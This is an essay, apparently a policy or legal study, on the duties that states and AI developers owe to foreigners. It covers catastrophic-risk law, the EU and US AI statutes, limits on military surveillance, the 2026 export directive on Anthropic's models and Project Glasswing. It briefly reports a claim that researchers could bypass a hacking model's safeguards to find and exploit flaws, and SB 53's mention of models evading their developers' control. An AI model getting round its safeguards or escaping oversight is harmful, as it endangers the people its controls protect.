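In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delaying preventive measures when an activity could cause serious and irreversible damage.

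Another argument rests on the right to life. States must avoid killing people arbitrarily and must also protect them, including from dangers that no human controls, such as natural disasters. The duty to protect could therefore apply to a rogue AI system. Some rulings also require protection from dangers that are uncertain or distant. If this argument is correct, states must keep assessing the risk and create laws on licensing, operating and supervising AI. Those laws would have to hold people responsible when something went wrong, though states would have some freedom over the details.

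The first weakness is foreseeability. In cases about police protection, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to particular people. That test would exclude most concerns about future AI. Druzin and his co-authors prefer the Human Rights Committee's broader language about reasonably foreseeable threats, and they cite a case in which the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could also argue that there is still time to protect people from AI, but that argument would be weaker once a developer was about to take an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

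European rulings on "dangerous activities" may support the argument better, because they have required states to regulate hazards such as waste sites and reservoirs near people's homes before any accident occurs. A state can be expected to inspect a dangerous reservoir even if no one knows when it will burst, and the fact that AI is less well understood is not a good reason to inspect it less.

The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest would require developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* calls this logical but concedes that it lacks enough international support. A weaker version permits a state to regulate under uncertainty but does not require it to. This would help A defend its AI laws against a complaint that they restricted trade, but it would not help Emeka if A chose to have no such laws. The argument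 therefore needs a version between these two, and most of the examples that support such a version concern the environment or public health.

Critics also say that precaution gives up too much. The law professor John McGinnis weighs AI's certain benefits against an existential danger that experts dispute, and would delay regulation until regulators know more. Druzin and his co-authors reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. That is a fair reply about extinction, but it offers less support for strict rules on ordinary cyberattacks, whose frequency and cost people can measure.

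Causation raises a different difficulty. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of making a virus without the model and a 3% chance with it. If the attacker succeeds, there is a two in three chance that they would have failed without the model, so a court that asked whether the model probably made the difference would say yes. If the chance without the model were 2%, that figure would fall to one in three and the court would say no, even though the release had raised the risk by half. This kind of proof matters when a victim seeks compensation, but a duty to regulate in advance should depend on whether the release would raise the risk. The Human Rights Committee says that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

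The argument that duties extend across borders is the least developed. It takes one paragraph, which relies mainly on the Inter-American opinion and says that the opinion's principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including AI. The paragraph does not mention *Duarte Agostinho*, in which the European Court had rejected the same approach the year before. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights describes its advisory opinions as a mandatory reference for states that apply the American Convention, but this gives them no such status in Europe, China or the United States.

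However, that step may be unnecessary when the risk is human extinction. Ana and Ben would die too, and they are within A's jurisdiction. If A has to protect them from extinction, it must regulate the developer, and its regulations will protect Emeka as well. The same is largely true of a pandemic that no country could keep out.

Emeka needs a claim of his own when the danger to him differs from the danger to Ana. For example, A might vaccinate its own population and then allow a risky release, or a model might be good at attacking an old type of power station that only poorer countries still use. In such cases, A could give Ana and Ben everything they were entitled to and still leave Emeka exposed. The argument is therefore strongest for the largest disasters, which threaten everyone, and weakest for smaller ones that would happen mainly abroad.

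### Whom the AI laws protect

Laws on AI avoid some of these difficulties by placing duties directly on companies. The European Union's AI Act does this mainly by territory. Under Article 2, it applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the provider is. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to providers and users elsewhere if a system's output is used in the EU. The affected people it lists are those "located in the Union". Ben would qualify if A were in the EU, but Carla would not.

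The Act would mostly not apply to a company in the EU that made a system only for export. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed banning EU companies from supplying foreign customers with systems whose use the Act prohibits in the EU, but the final law left this out. The Act could therefore stop a company from selling in France a system that scores citizens' social behaviour, but not from selling it to a government outside the EU.

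People abroad are better protected when the user is in the EU. A European bank that used AI to assess borrowers in Kenya would still have to follow the Act's rules for users. It is less clear that the borrowers could rely on the rights the Act gives to affected persons, such as the right to an explanation of some decisions, because they are not in the EU.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". A pandemic would be such a risk, so tests that protected people in the EU would protect Emeka too. He would lose that protection if the provider made a separate, more dangerous version for his country, which the Act would not clearly prevent. An attack that threatened only his country's power stations might not count as a risk at Union level.

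California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or specified crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition does not require the victims to be Californian or American, so deaths in other countries count toward the threshold.

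New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, also defines large-scale harm regardless of where the victims live. It takes effect in January 2027 and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. In both states, whether the law applies depends more on the company and its model than on the victim.

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | Whom it protects | Emeka's position |
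|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights | States that have joined it | People in their territory or under their control | Normally outside |
| Inter-American opinion | The state where the harm starts | People abroad with a causal link to the harm | Inside, if he can show the link |
| Duty to prevent transboundary harm | The state where the harm starts | Other states | Depends on his government |
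| EU AI Act | Providers and users with a connection to the EU | Mainly people in the EU | Benefits from precautions that protect them |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The public, with no limit by residence | His death or injury would count |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with a connection to New York | The public, with no limit by residence | His death or injury would count |

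The law can count Emeka as a possible victim without giving him a right. California requires large developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and can penalize them for not following those plans. But the law does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could honestly describe a danger to Emeka's country and still release the model.

The $1 billion threshold also treats countries unequally, though it appears neutral. An attack that destroyed a city's electrical equipment might cause more than $1 billion in damage in California but only $200 million in Emeka's country, where there was less equipment and it was worth less. The threshold for deaths and injuries does not have this problem, but it would not cover an attack that ruined thousands of people without killing or injuring more than 50 of them.

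Emeka could not sue under SB 53 in either case. Only California's attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the attorney general answers to the state's voters.

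## Rules by nationality and by need in 2026: surveillance, model access and cyber defence

AI laws mostly apply according to where a person lives or where a company does business, and seldom according to nationality. In 2026, however, two American decisions divided people by nationality. One limited whom the US military could watch with AI, and the other barred foreigners from two new models. In a third decision, a company chose which organisations to equip for cyber defence mainly by how many people an attack on them would hurt. If A is the United States, the five people in the invented case fare differently under each decision.

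### Limits on watching Americans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions in its contracts with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a later court opinion that describes the prohibited uses as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to include a term allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

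It is hard to tell whom the surveillance limit covered. "Americans" most naturally means citizens, which includes Carla abroad but may not include Ben. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* describes a limit on "mass domestic surveillance", which fits Ben, who lives in A, better than Carla. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, adds that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. For example, cameras that film everyone who approaches the Pentagon's doors are legal but might count as mass surveillance.

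No version of the limit covers Dev or Emeka. Anthropic left foreigners out deliberately, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He also put Americans first when explaining the refusal on autonomous weapons, saying Anthropic would not knowingly supply "a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". People abroad would probably face much of the danger from an unreliable American weapon. A refusal based on Amodei's other reason, that such weapons lack the judgement of trained soldiers, would protect foreigners as well.

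OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February and added stricter wording on 2 March. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". American surveillance law defines US persons as citizens, permanent residents, and certain American companies and associations. Ben would therefore be protected if he held a green card, but perhaps not if he were a student or temporary worker. Carla is a US person, but watching her in another country is not obviously "domestic" surveillance. A second sentence probably covers her, because it prohibits deliberate monitoring of US persons and omits the word "domestic".

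OpenAI reports that the Department of Defense's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), may not use its services without a new agreement. This term does not mention nationality, but it could help foreigners more than any other, because the NSA does much of America's spying on foreign communications. The term keeps OpenAI's models out of a good deal of that spying, at least for now. The Intercept (2026) was sceptical of OpenAI's assurances. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the department to run its tasks.

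Laperruque worries mainly about Americans. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may allow the military to collect Americans' data as long as it is not targeting them. He cites the US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans and about 97 million other people. OpenAI's wording on US persons would not protect most of those others, even if the military had set out to track them.

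### More power at home, fewer protections abroad

Both companies followed an existing distinction in American law. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, explains that the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution limits government surveillance of domestic communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 let agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. As Wittes described it in March 2026, Section 702 lets agencies target only non-Americans who are overseas. Ben's location therefore protects him from targeting, and Carla's citizenship protects her, while Dev and Emeka have neither protection.

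US law gives foreigners some privacy protection. A 2022 order by President Biden requires intelligence agencies to take account of everyone's privacy, whatever their nationality, and gives people from certain countries, mostly European, a way to complain. Irion notes that the order still stands but is unsure how much protection it offers under the present administration.

Defenders of the distinction point out that a government has far more power over its own population than over people abroad. It can arrest and prosecute its own people, and use what it learns to break up an opposition movement. Citizens are supposed to control their government by organising and voting, and spying on them can weaken their ability to do so. Most people abroad have much more to fear from their own government than from the US government.

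This is a good argument for stricter rules at home, but it supports rules based on location better than rules based on citizenship. The police who can arrest Ana can arrest Ben too, and immigration officers can also deport him. Carla is mostly out of their reach. The argument therefore supports limiting "domestic" surveillance more than it supports limiting surveillance of "Americans", and it gives no reason to exclude Ben for lacking a green card.

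People abroad may still need protection. They cannot vote in American elections and can rarely get an American court to hear them. The United States subjects some foreigners to force it would not use at home, such as drone strikes. It can also pass what it learns about people abroad to governments that have power over them. During the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, American officials gave the Indonesian army the names of communists.

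People abroad also cannot easily keep their data out of reach. As Irion recalls, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency had been collecting users' data from American internet companies on a large scale. Someone whose email, phone and employer all depend on those companies would have to give up a great deal to avoid them. Under the four-part test for inescapable effects, a dissident in a dictatorship friendly to the United States has a strong claim to protection because surveillance could get her killed. The claim is weaker for someone in a safe country whose records are stored but unread.

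Governments could accept these claims and still gather foreign intelligence. A government may have good reason to watch the officers of a hostile army. A rule against collecting everyone's data without suspicion would still allow that, while protecting nearly everyone abroad. Irion wants binding international rules, and suggests that the EU demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have. That would help Dev if he were an EU citizen, but Emeka's government has much less bargaining power than the EU.

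Another objection is that a private company should not be setting these limits. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Axios that it was reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities "consistent with the law". Ana can vote for people who would change the law, but Emeka cannot, and the law now gives him little protection. A company's contract may therefore be the only limit that applies to him, and it would be a weak one because only the company and the government could enforce it.

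### The dispute in court

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

The rulings so far conflict. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026),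 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Neither case will settle what the United States owes people it watches abroad. The appeals court considered whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and it accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude because it trained the model and could in theory push updates. Dev's hospital might make a similar complaint about relying on a model that someone else controls. The Pentagon, however, could order its staff to remove the product and switch to another supplier.

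### The directive of 12 June

Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5 is a related model with stronger safeguards for public use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, formally, Anthropic would need an export licence to give foreign nationals access.

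Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for every customer. Ana therefore lost her access too, even though the rule was aimed at foreigners.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for foreigners' access, and Anthropic withdrew both models | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted selected partners and their foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | A group of US organisations, for Mythos 5 |
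| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | The same group, while Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | The public for Fable 5, selected organisations for Mythos 5 |

The government had security reasons. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and make it find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The letter cited the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement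 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

The directive was much broader than the stated danger. Commerce often sends American companies private letters that restrict sales to particular customers, mostly in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Commerce had advised companies for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, did not count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

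### Who counts as a foreign person

Anthropic's statement refers to foreign nationals, which in ordinary language includes everyone without American citizenship. The Export Administration Regulations use a narrower term, "foreign person", which excludes US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees and people with asylum. Under those rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export.

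If the letter used the legal definition, Ben could have kept using the models if he had a green card, but not if he had a temporary work visa. The letter probably did use that definition, because Mayer Brown describes it as covering foreign persons. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also mentioned deemed exports when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had not published the letter when Just Security analysed it, so companies had reason to be cautious.

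Carla is a citizen and therefore not a foreign person. But the letter required a licence for any export, and software can be exported to an American who lives abroad. On that reading, Anthropic would need a licence to export to Carla because of where she lives, although nobody suspected citizens like her.

The rule was hardest on people working in the United States on temporary visas. An engineer at Anthropic could have helped build Fable 5, paid American taxes for years and still lost access to it overnight. Under the reciprocity argument for special duties among people who share a state, she would be an insider. The rule also created a problem for other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could mean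 asking millions of people for their passports.

### Allies who lost access

Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the directive took it away within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a crisis. At the G7, governments tried to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners", talk of which Chatham House expects to increase other countries' fears of a gap between those with access to powerful models and those without.

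In France, politicians from the far right to the far left said the ban proved that Europe could not rely on foreign companies for strategic technology, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that countries that depend on American frontier AI risk losing access whenever the United States chooses.

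Dependence probably caused little direct damage this time, because both models were new, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. But suppose Dev's hospital had relied on one of the banned models for years and had no quick substitute. With 50 late diagnoses a month, as in the earlier example, a shutdown from 12 June to 1 July would have delayed about 30 urgent cases. The hospital would have had no notice, and its payments and contract would have made no difference.

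Emeka uses no AI, so the ban took nothing from him directly. It may have made him slightly safer, if it kept a hacking tool away from people who might have attacked his country's power stations. Restricting foreigners' access can therefore help fulfil a duty to protect other foreigners, but it can also make them less safe if it denies the tool to the people who defend those power stations.

### Project Glasswing

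Anthropic tried to address that problem by giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. All 11 named partners are based in the United States. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and described the work as a priority for democratic states.

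On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that what they have in common is software whose failure under attack "could be catastrophic". For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access.

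The criterion counts people equally wherever they live. A flaw in software that runs water systems in 20 countries matters because of everyone who drinks the water. This applies a version of the dependence criterion to whole populations instead of one patient, and it gives Dev and Emeka the same weight as Ana. When a partner repairs an operating system, it can send the repair to every country where people use that system, so Dev and Emeka may benefit without knowing that the programme exists.

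Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. A hospital with old computers and no technical staff may install updates months late or never. Published repairs can put such a hospital in more danger, because attackers can study them to find the original flaws.

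### Who was left out

More than 170 of the UN's 193 member states had no organisation in the June group. Those countries may still be protected, since Anthropic says most of the new members provide infrastructure to many countries besides their own. But local systems can have flaws that no large vendor will look for. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that even India, with over 1.4 billion people, got only a few places, and that the organisations' names were not public.

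Counting the people an attack could affect favours large vendors and large countries. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants. If everyone in a country of 10 million relied on one hospital network, an attack on it could be a national disaster and still affect fewer than 100 million people. Anthropic used the 100 million figure to describe most of its partners and did not present it as a strict minimum, so smaller organisations may have got in, but they would have started at a disadvantage.

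The number of people at risk is also an incomplete measure of need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software vendor with a good security team serves 200 million people. Access to the model lowers its yearly chance of a major attack from 2% to 1%, which spares 2 million people on average. A hospital network serving 5 million people has almost no security staff, and access with some training lowers its chance from 30% to 10%, which spares 1 million on average. The vendor serves 40 times as many people, but helping it spares only twice as many. Each of the hospital's patients gains 20 times as much protection as each of the vendor's users.

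An organisation that cares about total harm would still help the vendor first, while one that gives priority to the worst protected would start with the hospitals. These priorities need not conflict for long, because giving one organisation access to software does not use it up, and Anthropic could in principle help both. Anthropic's ability to vet members limited how many it could admit, as did the risk that a member would leak or misuse the model. Each new member also had to be able to use what the model found, and the hospitals most at risk may have been the least able to meet the security requirements.

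In June, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic also expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Organisations still waiting for advanced tools therefore had little time.

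The American government also influenced who got access. In spring 2026 the White House opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while preparing to expand its own, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. When the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it did so only for American organisations. For a few days, a foreign engineer at an American power company could use the model to protect its customers, but an engineer at a power company in Emeka's country could not.

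On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a programme that has three levels of access. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and some individual researchers can apply for the first level. The highest level, which existing Glasswing members will join, is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government vet members together. A power grid operator outside the US may therefore need approval from the US government, which is not accountable to the operator's customers.

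### Nationality as a reason and as a warning sign

The table compares the three decisions, with the United States as A. The entries for the directive follow its wording rather than its effect, because in practice everyone lost access.

| Person | Surveillance limits | Directive of 12 June | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Covered by both companies' limits | Allowed | Benefits from repairs to software she relies on |
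| Ben | In doubt under Anthropic's, covered by OpenAI's if a permanent resident | Barred, unless a permanent resident or refugee | Benefits in the same way |
| Carla | Covered by Anthropic's, probably by OpenAI's | Unclear, because she lives abroad | Benefits if local companies install the repairs |
| Dev | Not covered | Barred | Benefits if his hospital installs the repairs |
| Emeka | Not covered | Barred, but uses no AI | Benefits if his power company installs the repairs |

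Rules like these can use nationality in two ways. It can be the basis of a duty, so that A owes Ana something it does not owe Emeka, because she is a citizen. It can also be a rough guide to risk, when officials expect foreigners to be more likely to work for a hostile state. Those officials may accept that foreigners matter just as much as citizens, and use nationality because they have no better information about each person.

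One way to tell the two apart is to ask what evidence would change the rule. If nationality is only a guide to risk, proof that a particular foreigner is trustworthy should be enough to give her access. The exemption for foreign staff at trusted companies fits this reading, and so does the lifting of the controls after the risk was reassessed. If Commerce had wanted to reserve the models for Americans as a privilege of membership, better safeguards would have been no reason to restore foreigners' access.

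Nationality was a poor guide to risk. Suppose 100 million foreigners use a model and 2,000 of them work for hostile intelligence services. Barring all of them would exclude about 50,000 harmless people for each spy. If 1,900 of the spies are among 5 million users from two hostile states, barring only those users would stop 95% of the spies and spare the other 95 million users. Neither rule would stop a spy who borrowed an American's account or an American criminal who got round the safeguards.

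Because a single attack could do so much damage, even a rule this crude might be worth having for a few days while officials look for a better one. The rule becomes harder to defend once officials can check what users ask for, who employs them and how they protect their accounts. The people it excludes should also be able to show that they are safe, for example by applying for a licence. But a licence that takes months to get is of little use to a small hospital abroad.

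The surveillance limits do much worse on the same test. An agency may fairly treat a foreign officer's nationality as one sign that he is worth watching. But mass surveillance collects data on people without any sign that they pose a risk. Evidence that Emeka was harmless would not give him the protection Ana has, because the companies' terms exclude him for being a foreigner abroad, not for anything he might do.

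## Safety duties toward foreign populations

If A's developer and government owe protection to people abroad, five duties cover most of what Dev and Emeka could ask for: to assess the risk to people abroad, prevent harm, warn people of danger, supply them with means of protection, and repair harm that happens anyway. The developer, its home state and the host state can all carry out these duties. "Host state" here means the state where the people at risk live, whether or not the developer does business there.

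### Duties that nobody has assigned

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right creates three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to help those who have lost it anyway. Even the right to physical security, he argued, requires police and courts as well as people leaving one another alone. A developer that repairs a dangerous model before release is acting on the first kind of duty, and a government that inspects the developer is acting on the second. Emergency aid after an attack falls under the third.

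Onora O'Neill pointed out a difficulty with duties to provide things. If Emeka has a right not to be attacked, everyone has a duty not to attack him. But if he has a right to a warning or to medical supplies, somebody in particular has to provide them, and until an institution assigns the task, it is hard to say who has wronged him by failing to do it.

In a 1988 article on "mediating duties", Shue proposed that people who cannot carry out a duty separately should create institutions that divide it among them. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), O'Neill distinguished primary agents of justice, usually states, which can assign tasks to others, from secondary agents such as companies, which normally do their part by obeying the law. She thought that where states are too weak to do their job, a company that could do some of it should not treat obeying the law as enough. Obeying the law also seems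 not to be enough for A's developer if A is able to regulate it and chooses not to.

These ideas suggest assigning each task to whoever is best placed to do it and naming a backup. The table applies this to the five duties.

| Duty | Main grounds | Who acts first | Who steps in | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Inescapable effects, dependence | Developer | Home state, with facts from host states | Whether the tests cover conditions outside A |
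| Prevent | Inescapable effects | Developer | Home state | Whether independent testers can get round the safeguards |
| Warn | Inescapable effects, dependence | Whoever learns of the danger first | Home state | The dates of discovery and notice |
| Supply protection | Dependence, common humanity | Developer for its tools, host state for installing them | Home state and other rich states | How many hospitals have installed a repair |
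| Repair harm | Having caused the harm, common humanity | Developer | A shared fund or the home state | What victims receive, and how soon |

The second column leaves out citizenship and territory because they give A no reason to act for Emeka. They are still why his own government must do its share rather than leave everything to A.

### Assessing risk where people live

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still learn little about its danger to people in other countries. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from Tanzania, where the government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads, and existing algorithms, trained on smooth American and European roads, did not work well there. The government and research scientists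 had to label local images and train a new algorithm.

Developers also choose which errors matter most. Anthony and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers can reduce false alarms or missed cases, but reducing one often increases the other. The better balance depends partly on local conditions. A false alarm is a small problem where a second test is cheap and quick, but it may be a large one where the patient has to travel two days for that test.

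Testing a model for dangerous uses in one country may miss risks in another. A safeguard that stops harmful requests in English may miss them in another language, and a simulated attack on one country's hospitals may reveal little about the risk to hospitals with older computers. Only the developer can test a model before outsiders have access to it, but host states know more about their own languages, equipment and medical services, so they should supply that information.

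A developer cannot run separate tests for nearly 200 countries, but it may not need to. If most hospitals use one of ten common systems, ten sets of tests would cover most of them. The developer could publish a list of the systems and languages it had tested, and an independent tester could repeat a sample. Host states with enough expertise can also do some of the testing. Australia, for example, plans to have its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If the institute shared its results, Emeka's government could use them without having an institute of its own.

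### How many deaths a precaution prevents

An assessment is of little use to Emeka if the people who act on it leave him out. The hypothetical release discussed earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. If A has 4% of the world's population and the deaths are spread evenly across it, 40 of those expected deaths would be in A.

The developer could halve the risk with a precaution such as three more months of testing. A's government judges that the delay would be as bad as 100 deaths.

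| | Deaths in A | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without the precaution | 40 | 1,000 |
| Expected with the precaution | 20 | 500 |
| Prevented by the precaution | 20 | 500 |
| Cost, expressed as deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Worth taking? | No | Yes |

The facts about the model are the same in both columns, but a government would reject the precaution if it counted only its own people and accept it if it counted everyone.

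A could reach the second answer without treating foreigners as equals. If it gave each foreign life one-sixth of the weight of a life in A, the 480 foreign deaths prevented would count as 80. Together with the 20 in A, they would equal the cost of the delay. Any higher weight would justify the delay, so a government can put its own citizens well ahead of foreigners and still have to accept it.

The table counts all 100 deaths from the delay as occurring in A. But if the delay mainly held up a medicine that people everywhere would use, only about 4 of those deaths would be in A. A government that counted only its own people would then compare 4 deaths with 20 and accept the precaution. It could reject the precaution only by counting foreigners who would benefit from the release while ignoring those whom the release would endanger, which would be hard to defend on any theory.

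All these figures are much more exact than real ones could be. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a survey shows that many experts are worried, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether one release carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, the precaution would prevent only 50 expected deaths worldwide and would not be worth its cost, so counting everyone does not guarantee a strict policy.

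Adding up deaths also does not fully determine what a duty not to harm requires. If the delay only reduced profits for the developer's shareholders, Emeka could object to trading his safety for their income even when the calculation favoured them. The calculation is more useful for ruling out a bad reason to reject a precaution than for proving that a release is acceptable.

### The precedent of carbon

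US administrations have already disagreed about whether to count harm to people abroad when they estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies have used the estimate to decide whether rules that reduce emissions are worth their cost. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, and the first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States.

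The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two approaches in 2020. With the same 3% discount rate for future damage, the worldwide estimate for emissions in that year was about $50 a tonne and the domestic estimate was about $7. A rule that cost $20 per tonne prevented would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only with the worldwide estimate.

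The domestic estimate was about 14% of the worldwide one, although the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. This is probably partly because the estimates measure damage in money, and people in rich countries have more money to lose. Even a worldwide estimate can therefore give less weight to a poor person's loss than to a rich person's. Counting deaths avoids that problem if each death is given the same value.

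In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised its central estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide to $190. Both this estimate and the Obama administration's included damage worldwide, so the increase came from other changes, including newer research and a lower discount rate.

The White House budget office also has general guidance on costs and benefits, Circular A-4. The 2003 version tells agencies to focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that gave agencies more reasons to include foreign effects in their main analysis, for instance when this might encourage other countries to do the same. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version. In May 2025 the White House went further on climate by telling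 agencies to stop putting a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it.

The 2003 wording combines citizenship with territory, so it includes Ana, Ben and Carla and leaves out Dev and Emeka. If a federal agency used it to assess a rule requiring the AI precaution, the agency would report 20 lives saved in its main analysis and the other 480 in a separate section. The rule would be harder to defend if it looked bad in the main analysis.

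Climate policy also shows that counting only the damage within a country's borders can understate the harm to its own people. Damage abroad can affect Americans through trade, migration or conflict, and a domestic estimate may miss these effects. The problem is greater with a pandemic, since an outbreak that starts in Emeka's country could reach A within days.

### Whose deaths developers count

Several developers have frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a number,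 and Meta's February 2025 framework refers to devastating effects on humanity.

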